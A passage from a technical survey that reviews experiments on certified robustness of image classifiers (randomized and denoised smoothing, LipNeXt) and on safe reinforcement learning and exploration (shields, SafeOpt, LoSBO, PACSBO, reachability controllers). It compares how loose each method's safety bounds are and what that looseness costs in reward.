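Two unrelated methods are called dual smoothing. Xia and colleagues split each image into two halves by taking opposite diagonals of every 2 × 2 block of pixels. A separate classifier labels noisy copies of each half, and the method adds the two sets of probabilities. If both classifiers choose the winning class with probability p, the certified radius is √2σΦ⁻¹(p), about 41% larger than for standard smoothing. Designers can instead keep the standard radius and add less noise.

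At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy by 3.6, 4.4 and 7.2 points with three training strategies. The theorem doesn't fully cover the version with the largest gain. It requires each classifier's answer to depend only on its own half, but in that version a denoiser cleans both halves together, on the assumption that an attack hardly affects the denoiser.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) instead choose a noise level for each image, because weak noise gives better accuracy at small radii and strong noise at large ones. An attacker might try to change the chosen level, so Sun and colleagues also smooth the model that chooses it. The final radius is the smaller of the distance over which the noise level provably stays the same and the distance over which the class does. They split the allowed error probability between these two guarantees, which keeps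 the overall confidence unchanged.

On CIFAR-10, the method improved certified accuracy over earlier methods of this kind by 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1. These gains are relative, so a 20% gain would be a rise from 40% to 48%, for example. The method needs about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

The best ImageNet results come from removing the noise before classification. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues did this with a single step of a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise, and passed the result to an ordinary pretrained classifier. The certificate stays valid because the denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier. More denoising steps don't necessarily help, since *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that they add randomness and reduce standard accuracy.

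The cleaned images still differ from real photographs, so Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues trained the classifier on noise chosen to produce the most misleading cleaned images (*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, 2025). The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Classifier behind the denoiser | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
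| Pretrained | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Further trained on ordinary cleaned images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Further trained on the most misleading ones | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The proof is the same in every row, so better training accounts for the improvement. But Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images, so the 64% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The result clearly shows that denoised smoothing works at this scale, but it's weaker evidence for the 5-point gain over the previous method.

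### Making certification faster

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network as linear near each image and calculates how noise passes through it. Certification was nearly ten times faster than with standard smoothing, and certified accuracy was higher.

*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote and calibrates its predictions on a separate set of images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also reduces certification to a single run of a network, but it limits the error rate only on average over images, whereas standard smoothing limits the chance of a false certificate for each image. An average limit still allows errors to be concentrated in one unusual group of images, so part of the reduction in computation comes from accepting a weaker guarantee.

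### Comparing the two approaches

The table compares strong results for both approaches under ℓ2 perturbations. Studies use different radii, so some smoothing figures are lower bounds taken from a larger radius, because an image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.14.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | LipNeXt: standard / certified | Smoothing: standard / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% / 81.7% | 84.3% / at least 74.9% |
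| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% / 55.8% | 80.1% / at least 63.4% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% / 41.2% | 79% / at least 74% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% / 22.4% | 79% / 64% |

The CIFAR-10 smoothing figures, as listed by Hedayatnia and colleagues, are for SmoothAdv, an adversarial training method from 2019. LipNeXt is competitive with smoothing at the small radius on CIFAR-10 but far behind it on ImageNet. This gap doesn't show that smoothing has tighter bounds, because smoothing works with any classifier, including powerful pretrained ones, whereas Hu and colleagues had to train a special architecture and left training on large collections of images and text for later work.

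LipNeXt is much faster because it certifies an image in one run, while Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image. Its guarantee is also worst-case, whereas smoothing with an error probability of 0.1% could give about 50 false certificates across 50,000 images. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses. However, with 100,000 copies, designers can lower the error probability to one in a million and reduce the cap on the radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The time needed for each image is the harder problem, especially for a vehicle that has to react immediately.

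### Why ℓ2 and per-pixel results are not comparable

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers the whole image. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, it changes each value by only 0.65 of a brightness step, while a per-pixel limit of 2/255 allows 2 steps. LipNeXt's 81.7% at 36/255 therefore doesn't beat the 65.1% that the interval-based method AD-CERT certified at 2/255 per pixel.

An ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of 0.43 to cover every per-pixel change of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10. SmoothAdv reaches 63.4% at a radius of 0.5, which is large enough, so it roughly matches AD-CERT, although its guarantee is statistical. Smoothing falls behind at 8/255, which requires a radius of 1.74. The best result that Li and colleagues report for smoothing at 1.75 is 18.7%, compared with AD-CERT's 35.8% at 8/255.

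Converting in the other direction loses even more. A per-pixel certificate of 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the entire perturbation into a single pixel value.

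## Experiments on shields under imperfect models

With an exact model, a well-designed shield reduces an agent's reward only as much as the safety rule itself requires. Few designers have such a model, and most have to estimate how other agents behave or group infinitely many positions and speeds into a finite number of cells. The shield must then allow for whatever the model leaves out. The effect on reward depends heavily on the task, and in some experiments the shielded agent earned more than the unshielded one.

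### Shields that helped agents learn

For their PAC-MAN experiments, Jansen and colleagues learned the ghosts' habits by watching them in small mazes and used that model to shield an agent in four test mazes. The agent gained 10 points for each dot and lost 1 for each step. Clearing the maze earned 500 points, and getting caught cost 500. These are averages over 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
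|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The unshielded agent could have made the same moves, so its lower score is due to training. The learner's only inputs were the distance to the nearest dot and whether a ghost was close, so a better learner might have needed less help from the shield.

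With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop them from surrounding the agent, which explains the low win rates in the larger mazes. The shield underestimated the long-run danger there, so a tighter bound would not have helped.

In a second experiment, a forklift had to collect packages in a warehouse without hitting other forklifts. Shielding it at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%. Shielding more crossings had very little further effect.

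### Stricter thresholds in SNAKE

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested a shield on a two-player version of the game SNAKE. Each snake tries to eat all its own apples first or to cut off its rival. While the shielded snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the collision risk of each turn available at the next crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

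An agent whose shield blocked turns with a collision risk above 1% earned slightly less in training than one whose shield had a 50% threshold. The strict shield kept the agent's snake away from apples whenever there was a small chance of a collision, which gave the rival time to finish its own apples.

This is mainly a loss from the constraint, since the threshold itself ruled out those turns. But it also gives a rough idea of what looseness would cost. A bound that overstated every risk 50 times would block the same turns under the 50% threshold, and here that would have cost only a little reward. (The agents also received a penalty for each blocked turn, so the two thresholds may have affected their learning in other ways.)

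### Agents that can't see everything

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that don't know exactly what state they are in. The shield keeps a list of every state the agent could be in, given its observations so far. It allows an action only if the agent will still have a way to reach its goal with no chance of failure, whichever state on the list is the real one. To build the shield, designers need to know which moves are possible but not how likely they are.

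In one of the six tasks, a rover had to cross a 6 × 6 grid to the opposite corner without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel. It had only noisy readings of its position and fuel level. Whenever the rover's next move might take it too far from a refuelling station, the shield made it turn back and recharge, so it often needed several attempts to cross.

In very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while the unshielded rover often got there in under 13 steps because it risked running out of fuel. The difference faded in longer episodes, because the shielded rover had more chances for its uncertain movements to work out.

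The rover's loss in short episodes comes from the constraint, because the faster policy sometimes runs out of fuel. Knowing how likely each state on the list is would not help, since a rule that permits no failures depends only on which states are possible. Better sensors might help, because a rover that knew its position and fuel level could safely go further before turning back.

Training led to large losses in other tasks. In one, the agent had to reach the far corner while avoiding patrolling robots. Without a shield, it learned to stay in a corner the robots couldn't reach and averaged −100, when the best possible average was 991. Across the six tasks, unshielded agents broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, and shielded agents never did.

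### Why coarse grids forbid too much

A shield that groups continuous positions and speeds into grid cells must forbid an action throughout a cell if the action could lead to an unsafe cell from even one point in the cell. If the shield has to forbid every action in a cell, that cell becomes unsafe, which can make its neighbours unsafe too.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, give an extreme example. A state circles the origin at a constant distance, and there is a round obstacle in the middle. Any state that starts outside the obstacle stays outside it. The grid has 16 cells, each one unit wide. Suppose the obstacle fits inside the middle four:

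1. The middle four cells are unsafe because they overlap the obstacle.
2. Each step turns the state by about 69 degrees. This takes the point (1, −0.1) to about (0.27, −0.97), which is in one of the middle cells, so the point's own cell becomes unsafe. The same happens to all eight cells that share a side with the middle four.
3. Each of the four corner cells contains points that move into one of those eight cells, so the corners become unsafe too.

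The shield now treats every state as unsafe, although every state outside the obstacle is safe. The entire loss comes from looseness.

A finer grid would reduce the problem but take more computation. Brorholt and colleagues change the coordinates instead. If the grid uses the angle and the distance from the origin, each step changes only the angle. A cell at a safe distance then leads only to other cells at that distance, so even a coarse grid works. The researchers prove that a shield calculated in the new coordinates is also safe in the original ones.

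They tested the idea on three systems, choosing grids that gave similar-looking shields before and after the change:

| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | Angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Ball that a player must keep bouncing | Energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
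| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle, and rotation speed relative to a fitted curve | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

The first two changes rely on quantities that stay constant when nobody intervenes, such as the energy of a ball in free flight. The researchers knew of no useful constant for the pole, so they ran the safety calculation for just three steps on a coarse grid, fitted a curve to the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, and measured the pole's rotation speed relative to that curve.

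The satellite earned rewards by reaching randomly placed targets. It scored 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the original shield and 1.50 with the transformed one. The original shield marked a wide area around the central obstacle as unsafe, although the satellite could safely fly there. This suggests the original grid's looseness reduced the reward a lot. But each shield allowed some actions that the other blocked, so looseness may not explain the whole difference. The gains were smaller for the bouncing ball, where the average cost fell from 37.6 with the original shield to 36.6 with the transformed one.

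### Calculating a grid by simulation

To build any of these shields, the designer has to work out which cells an action can lead to, but often can't calculate this exactly. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) instead simulates the system from a few evenly spaced points in each cell. The resulting shield for the bouncing ball took 19 minutes to calculate, while a method that encloses all possible outcomes took 41 hours on the same grid. With longer time steps, the enclosing method couldn't prove that even the starting state was safe.

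The simulations can miss a dangerous outcome between the chosen points, so the shield has no proof of safety. The researchers tested it with a player that acted at random. With four points along each dimension of a cell, they found no failures in a million runs, which supports a failure rate below about five in a million. With two points per dimension on a coarser grid, they found a failure. The experiments on changing coordinates used the same sampling, so those shields aren't provably safe either, even though the transformation itself is proven safe.

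When simulations miss possible outcomes, a grid can also appear less loose than it is. For an electrical voltage converter, the researchers obtained a shield on a coarse grid with two simulated points per dimension. With three or four points, the simulations found more possible outcomes, and the starting state was classified as unsafe. The first shield existed only because the simulations had missed outcomes that a sound method would have to count. It still never failed in testing, perhaps because the coarse grid exaggerated the danger by more than the missed outcomes understated it. A finer grid produced a shield with two, three or four points.

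The edge of the grid can cause looseness too. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2025) describes a tool that builds such shields automatically. A fast ball may leave the grid's range of speeds, so the user has to decide whether leaving counts as safe. If it counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting an already fast ball, even if the hit would be harmless. If it counts as safe, the shield allows more but does not account for anything that might go wrong outside the grid.

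### Shielding before or after learning

Designers can turn on a shield before the agent starts learning or add it after the agent has learned. The 2023 study by Brorholt and colleagues compared the two for a car that had to follow another car as closely as possible without crashing. The average penalty was 6,912 when the agent learned with the shield and 11,371 when the researchers added it afterwards. When they chose the shield's replacement actions more carefully, the second figure fell only to 10,768.

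The shield was the same in both cases and permitted the same policies, so the 39% difference is performance lost because of how the agent was trained. An agent that learns without a shield can come to depend on actions that the shield later blocks, and here the shield intervened about 13 times per run.

The SNAKE experiments had a different result. Könighofer and colleagues trained four agents to cut off the rival snake, then ran each for 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

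| Shield during training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 870 | 913 |
| 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| 1% threshold, with penalties for blocked turns | 776 | 919 |
| 50% threshold, with penalties for blocked turns | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. This is most likely because losing a game carried a large penalty, so the unshielded agent had already learned to avoid most collisions and there was little left for the shield to correct.

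The agents that had trained with a shield did much worse after it was removed. They had never experienced the collisions it prevented, and penalties for blocked turns only partly made up for this. Removing the shield gradually may work better. When Carr and colleagues switched it off suddenly, agents broke the safety rule in an average of 1,867 of 5,000 training episodes, compared with 27 when they phased it out. Neither approach guarantees safety once the shield is gone.

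### Building a shield from samples

Designers who don't know the probabilities in a model can estimate them from samples. The simplest estimate is the observed frequency, but a shield that relies on it can be unsafe. If an action fails 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten trials will include no failures, in which case the shield would treat the action as harmless.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces each estimate with an interval that is very likely to contain the true probability. The designers choose an overall confidence level, such as 95%, and divide the remaining 5% chance of error among all the intervals. With 1,000 intervals, each one may be wrong with a probability of 0.005%, half of it on each side. If an outcome never occurs in N trials, the upper limit on its probability is then

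1 − 0.000025^(1/N).

Suppose an action has a true failure probability of 0.001% and no failures occur in the samples. If the agent may fail with a total probability of at most 5%, the upper limit determines how many times it can take the action:

| Samples | Upper limit on failure probability | Times the agent may take the action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 0 |
| 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 4 |
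| 10,000 | 0.11% | 48 |
| 20,000 | 0.053% | 96 |
| True probability known | 0.001% | about 5,100 |

Even with 20,000 samples, the shield would overstate this risk by a factor of about 50. Whether this matters depends on how often the task requires the action.

Increasing the number of intervals is much less of a problem. If the designers don't know which moves are possible, they need an interval for every combination of a state, an action and a next state. One test environment had 225 states and five actions, so it would need 253,125 intervals. Getting the same upper limit would require only about 1.5 times as many samples per action as in the example with 1,000 intervals. The designers would also have to assume a minimum probability for any possible move, because otherwise no number of samples can prove that a move never happens.

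### Tracking the worst-case budget

The shield treats the intervals as a game. The agent chooses an action, and an imaginary opponent chooses the most harmful probabilities that the intervals allow. As in the version with known probabilities, the agent splits its risk budget q into budgets q′(s′) for the possible next states, but the rule is now

max Σ P(s′) q′(s′) ≤ q and q′(s′) ≥ β(s′),

where the maximum covers all probabilities P within the intervals, and β(s′) is an upper bound on the risk from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible against the opponent.

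Suppose the agent has a risk budget of 10% and wants to take a shortcut whose true risk is 8%. If the samples show only that the risk is between 6% and 9%, the shield deducts 9 percentage points from the budget. That leaves 1 percentage point for the 91% of cases in which the agent survives, so its new budget is 1%/0.91, or about 1.1%. With the exact risk, it would have been about 2.2%.

The researchers proved that every policy the shield permits stays within the cap for all probabilities in the intervals. If β is exact and the technical condition mentioned earlier holds, the shield also permits every policy that is safe for all those probabilities. In that case, the only policies it blocks despite their being safe under the true probabilities are those that would be unsafe under others the samples haven't ruled out.

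An earlier method also used intervals but built up a fixed list of allowed actions for each state. The researchers call it overly conservative. Every combination of actions on the list has to be safe, whereas a budget lets the agent take a risky action in one situation if it gives up another elsewhere. The experiments didn't include the earlier method, so they don't show how much this difference affects reward.

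A further theorem limits how much reward the shield can cost when the true probabilities are unknown. If β is exact, the shield permits a policy that differs from the best safe one in at most a share

ηH / (κ + ηH)

of runs. Here η is the largest error in the estimated probabilities, H limits the average number of steps until the safety question is settled, and κ is the margin by which some policy meets the cap even in the worst case.

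This limit can be very weak. Suppose H is 50 and κ is 5 percentage points. For an outcome that happens half the time, 20,000 samples with the confidence levels above leave an error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the formula gives a limit of over 90%. Reducing the limit to 50% would require reducing the error to 0.1 points, which would take about 200 times as many samples.

### How reward changed with the number of samples

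The experiments were more encouraging than this formula. The researchers tested two versions each of PAC-MAN, a data-streaming task and a grid world with bombs, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. They compared their shield with one that knew the true probabilities and one that used observed frequencies.

With few samples, agents behind the interval-based shield earned less reward than they could have, and their failure rates were well below the cap, as expected with a loose bound. As the number of samples grew, their rewards rose to nearly the level of agents whose shield used the true probabilities. The cap, the task and the learning algorithm stayed the same, so most of this gain probably came from tighter bounds.

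In a version of PAC-MAN where the agent sometimes moved in the wrong direction, small samples left the intervals so wide that no policy provably met the cap from the starting position, so the researchers couldn't build a shield. RECREG has a similar requirement for its backup policy.

The shield based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards, but it frequently broke the cap when the sample was small or medium-sized. Its extra reward therefore came partly from giving up the guarantee.

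The evidence for the safety of the interval-based shield comes mainly from the theorem. Each safety test used only 15 episodes, which is too few to check a cap of 1%, one of the caps used. An agent that failed in 3% of episodes would still have a 63% chance of completing all 15 without a failure. The theorem's guarantee holds with 95% confidence both during and after learning, but only if the simulator that supplies the samples matches the real environment.

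The tested shield was also stricter than the one in the theorem. To simplify learning, it added the same amount of spare budget to every possible next state instead of letting the agent choose how to divide it. As with ProSh's fixed formula, the agent may have to reserve budget for states where taking a risk earns nothing. Dividing the budget better might recover more reward without extra samples.

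### A guardrail that compares theories

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues tested on an exploding slot machine also assumes the worst, but it chooses among whole theories instead of probabilities within intervals. Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of an explosion if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1% |
| Second | 30% | 4% |
| Third | 10% | 20% |

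If the guardrail counts every theory with a probability of at least 5%, its harm estimate is 20%. Raising the cutoff to 20% removes the third theory and lowers the estimate to 4%, and a cutoff of 50% lowers it to 1%. The 50% cutoff relies on a single best guess, much like a shield that treats observed frequencies as the true probabilities. If the third theory is true, only the 5% cutoff gives a valid bound.

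A cutoff low enough for the guarantee to hold rules out a theory only when there is strong evidence against it. More simulations could narrow the interval-based shield's bounds, but an agent without a simulator has to gather evidence by acting.

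## Experiments on safe exploration

A safe exploration algorithm collects data on the machine it is meant to protect, so it can break something if its safety bound understates the danger. Researchers have mostly tested these algorithms on small machines for a few dozen trials and run larger tests in simulation.

### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues used SafeOpt to tune a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small quadrotor, while overhead cameras tracked it. In one experiment, the drone had to fly to a point one metre away while SafeOpt adjusted two numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts to errors in position and speed. A setting counted as unsafe if it performed much worse than the initial one. The researchers deliberately included settings that were certain to cause a crash among those SafeOpt could choose. Over 30 flights, SafeOpt never tried an unsafe setting, and it replaced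 a poor controller with a fast and smooth one.

A later experiment ended in a crash. The researchers used a different controller and judged both performance and safety by how closely the drone followed its target position. SafeOpt moved towards aggressive settings, which made the drone follow the target closely but amplified measurement errors. A better bound would not have prevented the crash, because the safety rule allowed these settings. When the researchers also limited how fast the drone could rotate, SafeOpt stopped before reaching them.

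The drone then flew in a circle, starting at 1 metre per second. SafeOpt used what it had learned at low speed to predict which settings would be safe at higher speeds, and safely reached 1.8 metres per second. At higher speeds, the drone would have strayed further from the circle than the rule allowed, so the constraint itself limited its speed.

None of these flights had SafeOpt's full guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues thought the proven confidence multiplier might be too conservative for experiments, so they replaced it with a constant value of 2. They explain that a constant roughly limits the risk of each trial, whereas the proven multiplier limits the risk of the whole series.

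### Failure rates with a constant multiplier

Other groups made the same choice. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) list implementations with multipliers of 2, 3 and 4. To check how reliable a multiplier of 2 is, they generated 100 random functions with a norm (the measure of complexity in SafeOpt's theory) of exactly 10. For each function, they simulated 10,000 sets of noisy measurements and checked whether the confidence intervals contained the whole function. On average, the intervals failed to do so for 27% of the sets. The test was demanding because all the measurements came from one quarter of the range that the researchers checked.

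An interval can also fail at a setting that SafeOpt never tries, so the researchers ran the algorithm itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. The table compares the constant multiplier with the proven formula for three values of B, the assumed limit on the norm. Final performance is 0% if the recommended setting only just meets the safety threshold and 100% if it is the best possible. The last row is for LoSBO, the researchers' own algorithm.

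| Method | Runs that never started exploring | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (exact) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

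With B = 2.5, the average failure rate was 0.86%, below the 1% the researchers had allowed. But SafeOpt's guarantee is supposed to hold for every function that meets its assumptions, and on one such function 13.4% of the runs were unsafe. An engineer with a single drone can't know in advance whether its behaviour resembles the average function or the worst one.

The safe values of B reduced performance. Even with the exact norm, almost a third of the runs never got past their starting point. The best setting was always safe, and a continuous range of safe settings always connected it to the start, so the constraint itself caused no loss. Raising B from 10 to 20 changed only the bound, so the resulting loss of 5.8 points came from the bound's looseness. The loss was small even though most of the runs were stuck, probably because the researchers chose each starting point at random from the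 safe region around the best setting, so many runs began with a fairly good setting.

The kernel, which encodes how quickly the function is expected to vary, can also be wrong. When the researchers set its length scale four times too long, SafeOpt became unsafe again, even though it used the proven formula.

### Basing safety on a slope limit

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, doesn't use the norm to decide what is safe. Its user supplies the same slope limit L that SafeOpt uses (a Lipschitz constant) and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. If a trial gives the measurement y, then a setting at distance d is safe when

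y − E − Ld ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, the measurement is 1, errors never exceed 0.1, and L is 3. Every setting within a distance of 0.3 is then safe. The proof takes one line: the true value at the measured setting is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most Ld on the way to the other setting.

LoSBO still uses Gaussian process intervals to choose which safe setting to try next. In the experiments it used a multiplier of 2, which could no longer cause an unsafe trial because the intervals don't affect the safe set. LoSBO's safety guarantee is also stronger than SafeOpt's in one respect, since it holds with certainty if the two limits are correct. But unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that it will eventually find the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they didn't encounter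 any.

LoSBO outperformed SafeOpt by 8.4 points even when SafeOpt had the exact norm. But LoSBO's slope limit, L, was only 10% above the steepest slope of each test function, which nobody could compute for an unknown function. The table includes results for a norm bound, B, of twice the true value, but none for a doubled L. Doubling L would halve the distance that each trial can certify as safe, so LoSBO might lose much of its lead.

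Fiedler and colleagues argue that a slope limit is easier to justify than a norm limit, because engineers understand what a slope means, whereas no known method turns realistic engineering knowledge into a norm limit except in trivial cases. In a later summary, they suggest deriving the slope limit from physics or detailed simulations. Estimating it from trials is circular, because those trials would already have to be safe.

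Tokmak and colleagues object that the slope and noise limits are usually unknown too. Their example also shows how steep a real function can be. If a controller multiplies the deviation from its target by a at every step, then over 100,000 steps a = 0.9999 reduces the deviation to less than 0.01% of its initial size, while a = 1.0001 makes it about 22,000 times larger. They use the example to explain why norms can be large in unsafe regions, but such steepness is an equally serious problem for LoSBO, because a slope limit high enough to cover it would leave almost no room to explore elsewhere. A slope limit is easier to understand than a norm bound, but for a system that can become unstable, it may be just as hard to choose one that is both valid and useful.

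### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) estimates the norm during the search. It uses a neural network to predict the norm from the measurements so far, then checks the prediction against thousands of random functions that fit the same measurements. The prediction must exceed the average norm of these functions by a safety margin. In examples where the true norm was 1, the required value fell from 5.71 with five measurements to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50. The bound therefore tightens with more data, whereas a SafeOpt user picks one value at the start and keeps it.

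PACSBO also estimates separate norms for the area around the settings already tried and for the whole range. A function that is smooth near the safe settings and rough elsewhere then needs a large norm only for the rough part. In a simulation where the true norm was 2, SafeOpt with a norm limit of 10 explored more slowly than PACSBO.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real one. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption can fail, especially if the real function is very complex, there are few measurements, and the random functions vary too little. PACSBO's theorem also covers only the norm estimate, and they left a proof of safety for later work.

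The 2025 successor by Tokmak and colleagues provides that proof. It generates 1,000 random functions, ranks them by norm, and sets the limit near the top of the ranking, discarding at most about the largest 8%. The proof now assumes that the real function's norm behaves like one more draw from the same distribution. With the settings used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that a whole run has at least an 89% probability of being safe. SafeOpt with a known norm and the same confidence setting would have guaranteed a 99% probability of a safe run, so estimating the norm weakened the guarantee considerably.

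The guarantee also means something different. Tokmak and colleagues concede that their assumption essentially puts them in a Bayesian setting, where probabilities describe which functions are plausible. A method can therefore be safe for most plausible functions and still fail often on a particular one, as SafeOpt did with B = 2.5.

In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low twice, well within the 10% allowed. But the researchers had built these functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the test favoured their assumption. On another function, with a norm of 5, the new method stayed safe and found the best setting. SafeOpt didn't find it in the available trials when its norm limit was 25, and it tried unsafe settings when the limit was 1.

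The researchers also compared the methods on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a walking robot with eight numbers to tune. The new method improved the reward in every task without an unsafe trial. On the two tasks with the most numbers to tune, SafeOpt hardly explored, even with a low limit on the norm. SafeOpt works on a grid of settings, and in six or eight dimensions the grid points were too far apart for it to use one safe point to certify the next. The new method searches small regions with finer grids, so its advantage on these tasks may come more from the grid than from the estimated norm.

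### Unusual noise

Most versions of SafeOpt assume that the noise is equally strong at every setting and that large errors are very rare. Radar measurements and network delays often break these assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) requires only a noise model that a computer can sample from. Before each trial, the algorithm draws many errors from the model and uses the largest as a limit on the noise. With the paper's settings and a single unknown function, it needs 71 draws at the first trial and 171 at the 200th.

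The multiplier then combines the limits from all the trials so far, as if every error could be as large as its limit and all the errors could skew the estimate together. It can therefore grow with the square root of the number of trials, which is the drawback of covering so many kinds of noise. With a norm of 1, an error limit of 0.03 and a regularization of 0.01 (one of the paper's other settings), the multiplier is at most 1.3 after one trial but can reach 4 after 100. The method also still requires a known norm.

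With ordinary noise, the new method performed about as well as standard methods. With noise that varied between settings and included more extreme errors, the standard method tried unsafe settings and the new one did not. The researchers had configured the standard method for errors of around 0.00001, but the typical error at a setting of 0.5 was about 0.1, so its failure shows the danger of badly underestimating noise and is only weak evidence about the effect of extreme errors. In a simulation of a Franka robot arm with ordinary noise, the new method completed 200 trials without breaking the safety rule.

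### Replacing the norm with sampled functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) removes the norm. The designer describes how to generate plausible functions at random, which may have sudden jumps. The algorithm generates many functions that fit the measurements and uses their lowest and highest values at each setting as its bounds.

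In one example, a standard theorem required 21,338 functions, but only 41 of them touched the edges of the resulting bounds. A newer theorem counts these edge functions afterwards, so it needed only 674 functions in the final round and 1,877 in total. Its bounds were also narrower over most of the range, because the highest and lowest values in a smaller sample are usually less extreme. Both theorems guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that the bounds contain the real function with a probability of at least 90%.

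How much narrower bounds enlarge the set of settings a system can use depends on how the safety value changes across settings. Suppose the system can use only settings where the lower bound on safety is at least 0. If the safety value falls steadily from 1 at setting 0 to 0 at setting 10, and the bound is 0.5 below it everywhere, the system can use settings up to 5. Shrinking the gap by 70%, to 0.15, extends the limit to 8.5, also a 70% increase. Now suppose the safety value stays at 1 until setting 9.5 and then drops steeply, reaching −1 at setting 10. The same improvement extends the limit only from 9.63 to 9.71, less than 1%, because the loose bound already allowed nearly all the safe settings. Narrowing the bounds in the middle of the allowed set adds no new settings, though it can help the system find the best one there.

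### Trials on real machines

Researchers have used a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motorised arm swings horizontally to keep a pendulum upright, to test PACSBO, its 2025 successor and the method based on sampled functions. Each method tuned two numbers in the controller. The table also includes the quadrotor's one-metre flights.

| Method | Machine | Trials | Unsafe trials | What the theory guarantees |
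|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | Quadrotor | 30 | 0 | Nothing for the whole series |
| PACSBO | Pendulum | 15 | 0 | A valid norm limit, with 90% probability |
| PACSBO's 2025 successor | Pendulum | 30 | 0 | A safe run, with 89% probability |
| Sampled functions | Pendulum | 20 | 0 | Safety in each trial, with 90% probability |

These records are too short to show that any of the methods is very safe. If each trial had an independent 5% chance of failure, a series of 30 trials would still have a 21% chance of having no failures, and a series of 15 would have a 46% chance.

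The record for sampled functions suggests that the safety bounds were loose. If each trial had carried the 10% risk that the theorem allows, 20 independent trials would have had an 88% chance of at least one failure. The pendulum's controller still improved substantially, but the researchers didn't run a less cautious method on the same machine, so nobody knows how much further it could have improved with tighter bounds.

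## Experiments on reachability-based safety controllers

A safe exploration algorithm judges a controller setting before each trial. A reachability-based safety controller makes its judgement during the trial, so it can protect a machine from a learning controller that would otherwise crash it. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested the usual arrangement on small quadrotors. Before the flight, a program solves the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for V(x), the smallest margin from failure that the drone can guarantee from state x against the worst allowed disturbance. The rule in flight is then:

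- If V(x) > 0, the learning controller may do anything.
- Otherwise, the safety controller takes the action that raises V most under the worst disturbance.

The safety controller therefore acts only at the edge of the safe set, which a loose disturbance bound moves inward.

### Learning to fly with a fixed bound

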